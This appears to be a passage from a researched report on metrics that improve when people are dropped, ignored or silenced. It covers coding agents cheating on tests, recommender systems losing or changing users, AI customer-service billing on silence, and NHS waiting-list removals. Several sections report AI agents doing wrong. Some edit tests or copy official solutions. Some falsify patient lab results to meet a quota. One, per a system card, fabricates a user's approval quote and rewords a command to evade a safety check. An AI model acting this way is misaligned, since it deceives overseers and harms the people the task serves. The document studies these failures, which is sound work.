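- **A way out.** When agents could flag a task for a human and stop, GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.
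- **Less access.** Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero, but the agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided that cost and stopped the editing, though the subtler methods still worked.

The second result suggests that some of the cheating happened because the agents had no acceptable way to report failure. Staff given impossible targets may cheat for a similar reason.

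These rates should be read with some caution. Because the altered tests are wrong, an agent that corrects one has broken its instructions but may have improved the software. Some test files also had unintended faults. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which reused the benchmark, excluded 54 of the 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 66 of the 348 conflicting ones because the altered files would not run or were missing something. Zhong and colleagues had checked that a correct solution failed each altered test, but that check could not detect files that don't run, because they fail every solution. An agent that edited one of the faulty files may have been repairing it.

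### Newer models

The figures from 2025 are out of date, and later ones vary widely with the model and the test. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (May 2026) found exploit rates from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Some exploits resembled lowering the minimum *m* in the care home. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and OpenAI's o1 tried to change a task's constraints so that they could meet them, especially on harder versions of the task.

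In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents one set of tests and kept back another that combined the same features the way a real user would. Every leading agent passed almost all the visible tests but did less well on the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues treat the gap as a measure of reward hacking. It may partly measure ordinary failure, though, since combining features is harder than building them one at a time, and the smaller models had larger gaps.

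*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI, reports the most striking changes. The researchers reviewed 3,810 attempts that had passed their tests to check whether each agent had earned the pass. Language models judged the attempts, and a violation was confirmed only with evidence that the agent had deliberately used a shortcut that affected its grade. Two of the researchers labelled 39 attempts by hand and agreed on 31, and the automated verdicts matched all 31. The table gives the results for SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult software tasks.

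| Model | Passed tasks compared | Share with a confirmed violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

In most of these violations, the agent found the official solution in the project's stored history and used it rather than deleting tests. The models ran under different conditions, so the table is only a rough guide to their tendencies.

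The comparison is also affected by which tasks are counted. It covers only tasks that a model passed, so if a model stops cheating on a task and then fails it, that task drops out of its count. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those 13. To check how much this mattered, Luo and colleagues looked only at the 36 tasks that both models passed. Fable 5's cheating rate on those tasks was still 67 percent, so most of the improvement was real.

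Developers publish some figures on cheating themselves. *Reward Hacking*, an online digest of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, says the model cheated on 37.5 percent of impossible coding problems, or 20 percent when the prompt warned against it. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45 percent without the warning and 37.5 percent with it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, says that model's rate of successful cheating during training was at or near the lowest of any recent model.

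The card also reports that some training tasks accidentally rewarded the model for guessing passwords and other credentials, which led it to cheat in similar ways on tasks outside that training. Anthropic removed the faulty tasks from later training runs. In rare cases during internal use, the model also got round safety checks. One check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and the model supplied a quotation that the user had never written. Another check was malfunctioning and blocking every command of a certain type, so the model reworded a command to keep the check from recognising it.

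Editing a failing test is a form of silencing, because the bug and the person who will run into it both remain. These results show that capable models will silence a signal under pressure, sometimes against direct instructions, and that training and prompts can change how often they do it. The results are weaker evidence about whether models would remove the person in need, because a model that deletes a file it has permission to edit may still refuse to harm a person.

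### Simulations with people in them

A few experiments do put simulated people within an agent's reach. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) contains 40 scenarios in which an agent is under pressure to reach a target. In one, the agent has to fill a quota of patients but finds only 30 who are eligible. It can miss the quota or, because it can edit patient files, rewrite the laboratory results of 25 ineligible patients. The agent falsified the data and justified doing so. This is reclassification in the opposite direction from the care home's, because the target rewarded a higher count and the agent added ineligible people to reach it.

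In *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), four language-model agents try to survive for 13 turns and can take power that simulated humans critically need. Taking it helps the agents survive but does not reduce a measure of human need. In Habdank's *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked to kill?* (2026), some agents let a simulated crew die after receiving adversarial messages, but the tests did not involve a deficit objective.

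In the closest experiment, a group can vote to expel its members. Rehm (2026) had five language-model agents share a simulated fishery for up to 12 rounds in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* Each agent needed seven units of fish a round, and any agent that ran out of fish and savings dropped out for good. The agents could propose laws, written as short programs, which took effect if a majority voted for them. A law could limit catches, share out savings or exile a member.

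In the harshest version, the sustainable catch fell to 28 units, enough for four agents but not five. Exile then helped because it freed resources for those who stayed, as removal did in the short-staffed care home. Rehm's main measure of success was whether the group completed all 12 rounds without anyone starving. Exile did not count against the group, so an exiled member affected the measure in the same way as one who was never hungry.

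Without extra help, only 1 of 40 groups succeeded in the harshest version, and it did so after passing a law that removed four of its five members. Rehm then tried two changes, each in 40 runs. Letting the agents reason at greater length raised the success rate from 2.5 to 27.5 percent, and so did giving the group a shared reserve of 100 units at the start. But all 11 successes with longer reasoning involved removing members, while 10 of the 11 with a reserve kept all five. Rehm notes that the identical success rates do not reflect this difference. The average number of members left at the end does, at 1.40 with the reserve and 0.82 with longer reasoning.

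The agents were mostly reluctant to expel anyone. In the ordinary runs, 16.9 percent of all proposals were to exile a named member, but only 1.6 percent of those passed. In a separate test, Rehm varied only the wording and timing of one exile law. It won 8.3 percent of votes when the ballot named a member who would be removed immediately, and 54.7 percent when the removal would happen later and the ballot named nobody. Most voters had understood the delayed version, since two-thirds of them mentioned the removal when they explained their vote. An eligibility rule in a public service is similar because it sets a condition without naming the people it will exclude.

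Telling the voting models that an expelled peer would not survive lowered their support for expulsion by 10 percentage points, while telling them that expulsion required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning lowered it by 28.

The experiment still differs from the case in question because the members were AI agents, not people a system was serving, they voted on their own fate, and nobody had trained them to raise the success rate. It does show that a measure of starvation can improve because a group has expelled members, and that language models will sometimes openly choose to expel them.

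### The experiment nobody seems to have run

Medical simulators have most of what a direct test needs, because their patients can die. *Precision medicine as a control problem* (2018) trained an agent to treat a simulated patient with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, whose chance of dying without treatment was 46 percent. The agent first learned to keep the patient alive without curing her. Deaths and recoveries both fell almost to zero, and most episodes ran to the limit of 1,000 steps. After about 1,000 episodes, it began to heal patients, and the typical episode shortened to roughly 500 steps. The agent could also have shortened episodes by letting the patient die, but it behaved as if death carried a larger penalty than a long illness.

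Designers usually make sure that an agent can't score well by removing the person in need. The sepsis simulator in *Off-Policy Selection for Initiating Human-Centric Experimental Design* (2024) explicitly scores the two ways a patient can leave, giving −1 if she dies and +1 if she goes home well.

A direct test would remove those two numbers. The agent would instead lose one point at each step for every vital sign outside the normal range, and the episode would end when the patient died. In the 2024 simulator, a patient dies when three vital signs are abnormal, and an episode lasts five steps. If a patient had two abnormal signs that no treatment could correct, the agent would lose 10 points if she lived, but only 3 if it let a third sign become abnormal at the first step. The imitation experiments suggest that an agent could learn this quickly, especially if many untreated patients died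 anyway and it saw early on how a death affected its score. A second test could give a language model the same scoring rule, with no training on it, and check whether the model would treat the patient or let her die to lose fewer points.

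## Do recommender systems score better by losing or changing their users?

A recommender system chooses which songs, videos or articles to show each user of a platform. Users who dislike its choices can leave, and many of the figures engineers use to judge these systems cover only the people who stay. In mathematical models and simulations, recommenders score better after losing the users they serve badly, and some learn to change users' tastes. There is much less evidence from real platforms. Most platforms also have a strong reason to keep their users, because they make money from them.

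### How an average improves when people leave

Suppose a music service has 1,000 users who like pop and 1,000 who like folk. It wants to minimise its average error rate, the share of recommendations that users don't want. The rate is 0.1 for pop fans and 0.4 for folk fans, so the average is 0.25. Each month, the fraction of each group that stays is one minus its error rate. After a month, 900 pop fans and 600 folk fans are left, and the average error rate is

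(900 × 0.1 + 600 × 0.4) ÷ 1,500 = 0.22.

The software has not changed, and nobody gets better recommendations. To reach 0.22 without losing anyone, the service would have had to cut the folk fans' error rate from 0.4 to 0.34.

| Month | Pop fans | Folk fans | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 900 | 600 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 810 | 360 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 729 | 216 | 0.17 |

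If nobody new joins, the average keeps falling towards 0.1. If 1,000 new fans of each kind join every month, the service settles at 10,000 pop fans and 2,500 folk fans, with an average error rate of 0.16. Folk fans are then a fifth of the users, although they are half of those who join. An engineer who saw only the average would think the recommendations had improved by about a third.

This attrition removes users even if nobody plans it. It resembles the case of the care-home robot that neglects residents until they leave, except that the software does not need to predict the departures.

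### When the software learns from those who stay

So far the software has stayed the same. In practice, companies often retrain it on data from their current users, so a group that shrinks also loses influence over what the software learns. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, analyse what happens next. They use "loss" for any measure of how badly the software serves someone, and a retention function for the fraction of a group that stays at a given loss. The function can have any smooth shape as long as it falls when the loss rises. One minus the error rate is one example. The size of each group then changes as follows:

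next round's users = this round's users × retention + new arrivals.

After each round, the software adjusts to minimise the average loss of its current users. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that this can turn a fair system into an unfair one. Even a balance between two groups with equal sizes and equal losses is unstable if a small change in the groups' sizes changes their losses enough and users' decisions to stay depend strongly enough on those losses.

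In one of their examples, the software chooses a single number. Half of the users want −1 and half want 1, and each user's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen number and the one they want. The software minimises the average loss by choosing the average of what users want. At first this is 0, which gives everyone a loss of 1. If, by chance, slightly more users want 1, the software's choice moves towards 1, so those users have a smaller loss and more of them stay. If equal numbers of each group arrive each round, and the probability that a user stays is *e* to the power of minus their loss, a small lead grows by about 10 percent each round.

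If a fraction *a* of the users want 1, the average loss is 4*a*(1 − *a*). It is highest, at 1, when the groups are the same size, which is also when the software treats them equally. It falls to 0.36 when one group makes up 90 percent of users, and approaches zero as that group's share approaches 100 percent. Meanwhile, the loss for each user in the other group rises from 1 towards 4.

If the loss is the distance rather than the squared distance, the software switches to the larger group's number when the groups differ even slightly in size, and no retention function can keep the balance stable.

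Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated software that sorts cases into two classes for two groups of users. The software began close to a rule that was accurate for both groups. Random variation then left one group slightly smaller, and the software adjusted to suit the larger one. In most runs, accuracy for the smaller group was falling rapidly after about 300 rounds.

### Minimising the worst loss

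Their remedy is to replace the average loss with something close to the worst loss of any group. A company often doesn't know which group a user belongs to, or even what the groups are, so they use distributionally robust optimisation, which needs only a lower limit on the size of the smallest group that the designers want to protect. This method minimises the average loss under the least favourable way of giving some users more weight and others less, within a limit set by that group's size.

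In practice, the designers choose a threshold η and the software minimises the average of

max(0, loss − η)².

Users whose loss is below the threshold get no weight, and those whose loss is far above it get the most. In the simulation with two classes, this weighting kept the smaller group's accuracy at about 0.8.

Hashimoto and colleagues then tested the method on people using software that suggests the next word as they type. They trained five versions with the ordinary method and five with the robust one, using tweets in African-American English and Standard American English and varying the share of each dialect. Crowdworkers used one version to retype ten tweets in one of the dialects, then rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers collected 1,000 responses. For the minority dialect, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out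 of 5, and the share who would continue from 0.7 to 0.85. Satisfaction and retention fell slightly for the majority dialect.

The researchers assigned each participant a dialect, regardless of how that person spoke, and surveyed them once. They then used the answers to simulate users leaving over several months, instead of tracking real users, because a live test would have cost too much.

The method may also focus on faulty or malicious data, because a few corrupted records with high losses look much like a badly served minority. Hashimoto and colleagues consider it unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans or university admissions, where the people with the highest losses may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination.

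Minimising the worst loss also rewards losing people, because the maximum falls when the worst-off person leaves, as in the care home. The method helps here because the software is fitted to its current users each round and does not plan who will be there in the next. A system that planned ahead to minimise the worst loss could still gain by driving out the group hardest to serve.

### What decides whether a group stays

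Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, show that the process reinforces itself. Their main condition is that a group gets better decisions, and so keeps more of its members, when its share of users grows, while the other group gets worse ones. Under this condition, a group whose share starts to fall keeps losing ground. If the groups' losses eventually settle, their relative sizes are

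(ratio of arrivals) × (inverse ratio of departure rates).

For the music service this gives 1 × 0.4 ÷ 0.1 = 4, which matches the 10,000 pop fans and 2,500 folk fans. If retraining lowered the pop fans' error rate to 0.05 and raised the folk fans' to 0.5, there would eventually be ten pop fans for each folk fan.

Zhang and colleagues also find that common fairness rules, such as using the same cut-off score for both groups or giving both the same share of positive decisions, can fail to prevent this. If people leave because of errors, designers need to equalise the error rates, which keeps the groups in proportion to their arrivals. They need a different rule if people leave for another reason, such as being refused a loan. Equalising error rates can also mean worse service for the well-served group. If the music service could not improve on 0.4 for folk fans, it could satisfy the rule only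 by giving pop fans worse recommendations.

The outcome also depends on who replaces the people who leave. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) simulates a platform with 1,000 users in two groups, on which anyone who does not receive a particular recommendation leaves. A newcomer replaces them, and the larger a group is, the more likely the newcomer is to belong to it. The group less interested in the recommended item shrinks from 504 users to 89 after 10,000 steps. The members who remain are unusually interested in the item, so a survey of current users would find few complaints in either group. Much of this decline comes from the replacement rule. With a constant supply of newcomers from both groups, as in the music example, the smaller group would recover some of its losses each round.

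*Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines when users with popular tastes and users with niche tastes both keep using a recommender system. In its model, users visit more often after a good recommendation and less often after a bad one. If the data describing the two groups are different enough for the software to tell them apart easily, both groups stay whatever their sizes. If the data are similar, niche users start to leave once the share of users with popular tastes passes a threshold. In one simulation, the threshold was 35 percent. Both groups stayed when a quarter of users had popular tastes, but the niche users left when half did, even though they were not a minority.

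The threshold also moves as people come and go. In another simulation, both groups visited more often at first. The threshold then fell below the popular group's share and the niche users began to leave, which an early test of such a system could have missed.

Shashidhar and colleagues also analysed about 410 million interactions on a commercial music platform. They counted users as having left after 30 days without activity. Close to half of those who mostly chose niche items left, compared with a quarter of those who mostly chose popular ones. Users who left had also tended to click on items further down the list, which suggests that the top recommendations suited them less well. The theory predicts this pattern, but the data don't establish its cause. Niche listeners might leave more often for other reasons, such as gaps in the catalogue. The result that niche users disappear in the long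 run comes from a simulation fitted to the data.

### Changing who the users are or what they want

In these models, the software scores better when people leave, but it does not learn to make them leave. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when a system would learn to do so. A news recommender that predicts what people will click can become more accurate by getting better at predicting its existing users. It can also become more accurate by driving away users who are hard to predict or by changing the interests of those who stay. Inflammatory articles might do both, by putting off moderate readers and making the others keener on similar stories.

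A recommender system may have an incentive to lose or change its users and still never act on it. If it learns only from the immediate result of each recommendation, nothing in its training rewards it for making future users more predictable. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden. Changing the training method can reveal it, even if the objective stays the same.

They demonstrate this with an agent that plays a simple game against its own previous move. Cooperating loses it half a point now and gains it a full point at the next step. The designers want it to consider only the current step, so it should never cooperate. Agents with ordinary training mostly behaved as intended, but many began cooperating when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many copies of an agent at once and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. A copy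 that has been cooperating tends to have a higher score when scores are compared, so the selection favours it. Even without this selection, Q-learning, a common method in which an agent estimates the value of each action, failed in three of five runs.

Something similar could happen at a company that runs several versions of a recommender for a few months and keeps the one with the best figures. Versions that happened to lose the users who were hardest to please would have an advantage, even if each version had learned only from immediate clicks.

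Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Readers became more interested in any topic the recommender put at the top of the page, and visited more or less often depending on how much they liked the top article. Population-based training made the recommender's predictions accurate sooner. It also changed readers' interests faster and further, and the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of reader usually remained. The researchers had built both effects into the simulation, so it shows only that the training method can strengthen them.

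The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each copy of the agent to a different copy of the environment at every step. If an agent makes its environment easier, the next agent there gets the benefit. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to near its ordinary level in the simple tests, although in one setting agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. It did not work well on the simulated news site.

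### Evidence that recommenders change preferences

A recommender that plans ahead has a more direct incentive to change what people want. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a recommender that maximised immediate engagement with one that maximised engagement over time. The simulated users' preferences could change, and users with certain tastes were easier to please because their choices were more predictable.

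The researchers scored the same recommendations against both the preferences users had at the time and those they had started with.

| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by original preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Plans ahead, with a penalty for changing preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The recommender that planned ahead scored best on users' current preferences but slightly below zero on their original ones. It had shifted most users towards the same tastes. The short-sighted recommender also shifted users' tastes, but by less, so a short planning horizon does not guarantee that users will keep their original tastes.

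The penalty measured how far users' preferences differed from their original ones and from those they would have developed under random recommendations. It largely prevented the shift but somewhat reduced engagement. Some changes in taste are welcome, and a system that prevented all of them would be bad at introducing people to new music.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, found similar behaviour in a simulation of political content. A Q-learning recommender consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations, because this made later recommendations that matched their new views more successful. They also explain why a platform might not notice. Suppose two students click on the same three articles about university politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the photographs.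 Their records are identical, so the platform can't tell what either student thinks or whether a later article has changed their views.

These experiments show what software can learn to do with simulated users. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which changing users' preferences would raise the system's score. They wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice.

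A large randomised experiment on a real platform shows that people's behaviour and a platform's recommendations affect each other over time. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports that a temporary campaign, part of a content-moderation effort meant to do social good, had lasting effects on engagement. The campaign changed what people did, the recommender learned from the new behaviour and rearranged their feeds, and the platform became more engaging as a result. The evidence points to a change in the recommender rather than persuasion or novelty alone. But it does not show that the software changed anyone's tastes, since engagement would also rise if the new feeds suited tastes that people already had.

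### Platforms usually want to keep their users

The main reason to doubt that platforms will try to lose users is that they earn money from subscriptions and advertising, so they usually lose revenue when someone leaves. In the first month of the music example, the average error rate improves, but if each user receives one recommendation a month, the number of successful recommendations falls from 1,500 to 1,170. A company that earned money from each success would therefore earn less as users left.

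Whether the score is positive or negative matters here, as it did in the imitation experiments. A platform that maximises hours of use has a reason to keep its users, including those who would be better off leaving. It may also have a reason to change their tastes, as happened in Carroll and colleagues' simulation when the recommender planned ahead.

Rewarding retention does not protect everyone, however. Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback*, study a recommender that maximises the number of items a user likes before leaving. It doesn't know which type of user it is serving, and a user leaves after the first item they dislike. In one example, there are two equally common types of user and two categories of content, and the users like the items with these probabilities:

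| | First type of user | Second type of user |
|---|---|---|
| Category A | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Category B | 0.79 | 0.81 |

A recommender that always offers category B serves both types fairly well and gets an average of 4.01 likes per user. The best policy is to always offer category A, which gets an average of 9.55. Users of the first type then like an average of 19 items before they leave. Nine in ten users of the second type leave after the first recommendation, and their average is 0.1 likes, down from about 4.3 when the recommender always offers B. The policy still scores higher overall because the likes gained from the first type far outnumber those lost from the second. Always offering A scores higher than always offering B as long as the first type makes up more than about 21 percent of users.

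Whether the pressure to lose users or to change them is stronger therefore depends partly on whether the score is an average or a total. Losing badly served users improves an average error rate, but a total of clicks or payments usually falls when anyone leaves, unless keeping that person means serving others less well. This conflict between users is strongest when the software has to make the same choice for people with different tastes, and weaker when it can tell them apart early and serve each separately.

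A company may face both pressures at once if its managers watch revenue while its engineers train the software to minimise average error. New users may then keep revenue growing for a while even as one group leaves, which can hide the loss. The loss is even harder to notice when people leave without complaining.

An organisation loses its financial reason to keep people when they cost more than they bring in. A health insurer can save money when its sickest customers leave, and a public hospital usually earns nothing extra by keeping someone on its waiting list.

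## Do complaint counts and waiting lists reward silence and removal?

Complaint counts and waiting lists can reward silence and removal. Some companies that sell AI customer service count a customer who stops writing as one they have helped. NHS England, which oversees the public health service in England, has paid a fee for extra records that hospitals clear from the waiting list. Neither practice proves that anyone has gone without help, since the customer may have received the right answer and the patient may have had the operation without anyone updating the list. But the figures would look the same if the customer had given up or the patient still needed the operation.

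### When silence counts as a resolution

Intercom sells businesses an AI agent called Fin, which answers their customers' questions, and charges them $0.99 for each "resolution". According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a customer can confirm a resolution by writing something like "Ok thanks". If the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help, Intercom assumes a resolution and charges the same amount.

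| What the customer does | Does Intercom charge for a resolution? |
|---|---|
| Confirms that the answer helped | Yes |
| Leaves after an answer without asking for more help | Yes |
| Leaves after Fin asks a clarifying question | No |
| Leaves before Fin has given any answer | No |
| Asks for a person | Usually not |
| Returns to the same conversation for more help | No, and Intercom deducts the earlier charge |

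An exception applies when a business has Fin collect details before a member of staff takes over. If a customer asks for a person and then goes quiet without supplying the details, Intercom still marks the conversation as resolved and charges for it. According to Fin's pricing page, businesses that use Fin with another company's helpdesk software pay nothing for a customer who has asked for a person. For these businesses, 24 hours of silence after the last answer counts as an assumed resolution.

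Sher also covers frustrated customers who leave. Intercom charges for their conversations unless Fin detected the frustration and passed them to a person. It deducts the charge if they return, even in a later billing period. This is a real safeguard, but it misses customers who phone instead or cancel their accounts.

Zendesk, a competitor, also charges per resolution but adds a check. For its standard messaging agent, Zendesk waits for 72 hours of inactivity, and then an AI model must confirm that the agent's response was relevant. For its advanced agents, a language model judges from the conversation whether the agent dealt with the request. By default, it does this two hours after the first message in a chat and 72 hours after the first message in an email exchange.

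This check should catch answers that are plainly wrong or irrelevant. But the model can only read what the customer wrote. If an agent tells a customer that her refund will arrive within five days, nobody can know two hours later whether it will.

Suppose 100 customers contact a business. The agent helps 40 of them, another 30 give up after an unhelpful answer, and the other 30 ask for a person. If the business counts every silent customer as satisfied, the resolution rate is 70 percent. Now suppose the agent delays handovers by suggesting one more article or asking customers to rephrase, and 20 of the 30 who wanted a person give up as well.

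| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Customers helped | 40 | 40 |
| Customers who gave up | 30 | 50 |
| Customers who reached a person | 30 | 10 |
| Reported resolution rate | 70% | 90% |
| Charge at $0.99 each | $69.30 | $89.10 |

Helping one of those 30 customers would have raised the rate by one point, and so would wearing her down until she gave up. In the care home, helping the worst-off resident and removing her likewise had the same effect on the total. A check like Zendesk's would weaken the incentive to wear customers down but wouldn't end it. If the check caught half of the customers who gave up, the rate would rise from 55 to 65 percent instead of from 70 to 90.

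These billing rules are not evidence that either company's agent wears people down. A business that buys such an agent can read the transcripts, and it loses money when annoyed customers go elsewhere. The danger would be greater if a developer trained an agent to maximise the resolution rate, because the training would reward it equally for solving a customer's problem and for wearing the customer down until they gave up.

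### Tests that measure the need itself

In a simulation, researchers can see what the customer wanted and why she stopped writing. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on 2,500 complaint scenarios built from real exchanges on the social network X. The simulated customer began with a partial account of what went wrong, revealed more depending on how the agent responded, and then either accepted a resolution or gave up. A language model also rated each conversation from 1 to 5 on how the agent treated the customer, how it ran the process and how fair the outcome was. The table shows the results for airline complaints, with the average of the three ratings.

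| Model | Accepted a resolution | Gave up | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 5% | 3.54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92% | 8% | 3.61 |
| Qwen3-32B | 86% | 14% | 2.93 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 22% | 2.85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 29% | 2.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 39% | 2.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 53% | 46% | 2.40 |

If everyone who stopped writing had counted as helped, all seven models would have scored at least 99 percent. This measure would not have distinguished an agent that lost one customer in twenty from one that lost nearly half.

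Counting the customers who accept a resolution is a better measure than counting those who stay silent, but it can also mislead. More customers accepted a resolution from Llama 3.3 70B than from Gemini 2.5 Flash, although Llama's conversations were rated lower. Ng and colleagues also found that agents often offered compensation before they understood the complaint. The agents did much better when they had all the customer's information from the start, which suggests that they were offering money instead of asking the questions they should have asked. In a separate test, written guidance on procedure cut the share of customers who gave up on DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 11 to 2 percent.

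Most of these models are now old, and the customers were simulated. GPT-5 was also the main judge, including of its own conversations, though Ng and colleagues checked the rankings with judges from three other model families.

*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored whether an assistant completed a task separately from whether it met the needs the user had expressed. It tested 20 models on 806 tasks in six areas, including customer service and travel planning. Each task came with several simulated users who had the same problem but different needs and habits. A user might want plain language, for example, or be slow to trust advice, and the assistant had to work this out from the conversation. Models that scored well on completing tasks did not necessarily score well on meeting needs.

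In travel planning the two scores can conflict. The original version of the task gives credit only if the user's choice is recorded, but some users want to compare more options or put off the decision. An assistant could complete the task by hurrying them into choosing. Deng and colleagues therefore left travel out of their main comparison of task performance.

Their measure still scores a need only after the user has expressed it and the assistant has had a chance to respond. A simulated user who leaves before mentioning what she wants therefore adds no unmet need to the score, just as a customer who gives up without complaining adds nothing to a complaint count.

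### Making complaints harder to file

A company can also cut its complaint count by making it tiresome to complain. The marketing researchers Anthony Dukes and Yi Zhu analysed this in *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers* (2019). In their model, a customer who wants a refund first reaches an agent with little authority to pay one. Reaching someone more senior takes time and effort, which they call a hassle cost. Some customers decide the refund isn't worth the effort, and the company keeps the money. The approach is riskier for a company whose annoyed customers can easily go elsewhere.

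Because AI agents are cheap and don't tire, they make it easier to help people, but they also make it cheaper to wear people down. Suppose a company owes 100 customers $30 each, and 60 of them give up before getting past the first agent. The company saves $1,800. If each of the 100 customers spends half an hour with a first agent who earns $20 an hour, wages take $1,000 of that. An AI agent could hold the same conversations for very little, so the company would keep nearly all of the $1,800.

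The economist Albert Hirschman described a related problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). The customers who care most about quality, and who would have complained loudest, are often the first to leave. Economists usually expect the lost revenue to make a company improve, but an organisation whose income is safe may be relieved to see these customers go. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railways, which did not improve when shippers switched to lorries, because the state covered the losses and the customers most likely to demand better service had gone.

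A recommender platform usually loses income when users leave, which gives it a reason not to drive them away. That safeguard is weaker for a public body or a monopoly, which may lose only the people who criticise it.

Suppressed complaints can also make software look better. In October 2021 the *Wall Street Journal*, using leaked internal documents, reported that Facebook had added steps to its hate speech reporting process and that people then filed fewer reports. At the time, Facebook published a "proactive detection rate", the share of the hate speech it removed that its own systems had found before anyone reported it. If software finds 90 posts and users report another 10, the rate is 90 percent. If extra steps stop half of those users from reporting, the rate rises to about 95 percent, although the software has found nothing more and five hateful posts stay up.

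Facebook's vice president of integrity, Rosen, replied in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*. The proactive rate had risen from 23.6 percent to over 97 percent, but Rosen agreed that it does not show what the company misses. He asked people to judge Facebook instead by prevalence, the share of content views that contain hate speech. Prevalence was about 5 views in 10,000, down by almost half from three quarters earlier.

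Prevalence is the better measure because it does not depend on anyone complaining. But it is an average over all views, so it can be low while a small group sees a lot of abuse. It also falls if those people leave, because their views drop out of the average. In his reply, Rosen did not address the charge that Facebook had made reports harder to file.

### Clearing records from the NHS waiting list

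The waiting list for planned hospital care in England counts pathways, which normally run from a referral to the start of treatment, so a patient waiting for both a hip operation and a cataract operation is counted twice. The list shrank by more than 312,000 pathways in the year to March 2026. NHS England's *“Huge moment” as the health service hits 18-week target* (2026) describes this as the largest yearly fall in 16 years, and reports that patients started treatment or completed their care on a record 18.6 million pathways.

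Part of the fall came from validation, which means checking whether the people on the list should still be there. Watson and Fisher (2025) of the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, explain in *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down* that staff may delete duplicates and errors, ask patients whether they still want treatment, or have a clinician judge whether they still need it. Validation is useful because some people on the list have already paid for private treatment or left the country, and offering them appointments wastes time that other patients need. Official guidance requires hospitals to check patients after 12 weeks on the list and every 12 weeks after that, according to a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Health Services*.

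In 2025-26, NHS England also paid for extra validation. In *Surgery* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, the health minister Karin Smyth gives the rate as £33 for each additional "clock stop" above a baseline agreed with the provider. A clock stop is the event that ends a pathway, such as the start of treatment or a decision that the patient does not need any. Stuart Andrew, the Conservative shadow health secretary, lists payments totalling £32.535 million for the year in *Repeated parliamentary attempts to obtain information on NHS waiting-list validation and removals* (2026), which he sent to the statistics regulator. At £33 each, that would cover about 986,000 clock stops.

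The fee is the same whether a removal is right or wrong. There are safeguards: a clinician must agree before a patient is sent back to the doctor who referred her, and the patient and her GP should both get a letter. But MPs have raised cases in which patients lost their places on the waiting list after missed appointments or repeated validation messages. A hospital that treats an unanswered message as a sign that the patient no longer needs care makes the same assumption as Intercom does about a customer who stops writing.

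In an answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Surgery*, the government said it holds no central count of the pathways that validation has removed, so nobody can say how many removals the money paid for. The nearest figure is an estimate that about 250,000 more pathways left the list during a validation "sprint" between April and June 2025 than in the same period a year earlier.

### How much of the fall came from removals?

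Analysts therefore rely on a different quantity, which they can calculate from the published totals:

unreported removals = list at the start + new referrals − completed pathways − list at the end.

If a list starts the month at 1,000, gains 200 referrals, records 170 completed pathways and ends at 1,000, then 30 pathways have left the list without explanation. NHS England's *Derived unreported removals* stresses that these unreported removals are not the same as removals through validation. Many are clerical. Hospitals report only the pathways that ended in the current month, so if a patient starts treatment in March and staff don't record it until May, her pathway leaves the list but may never appear among the completed ones. Others are removals of duplicates, referrals to a hospital that doesn't offer the treatment, and patients who missed their first appointment.

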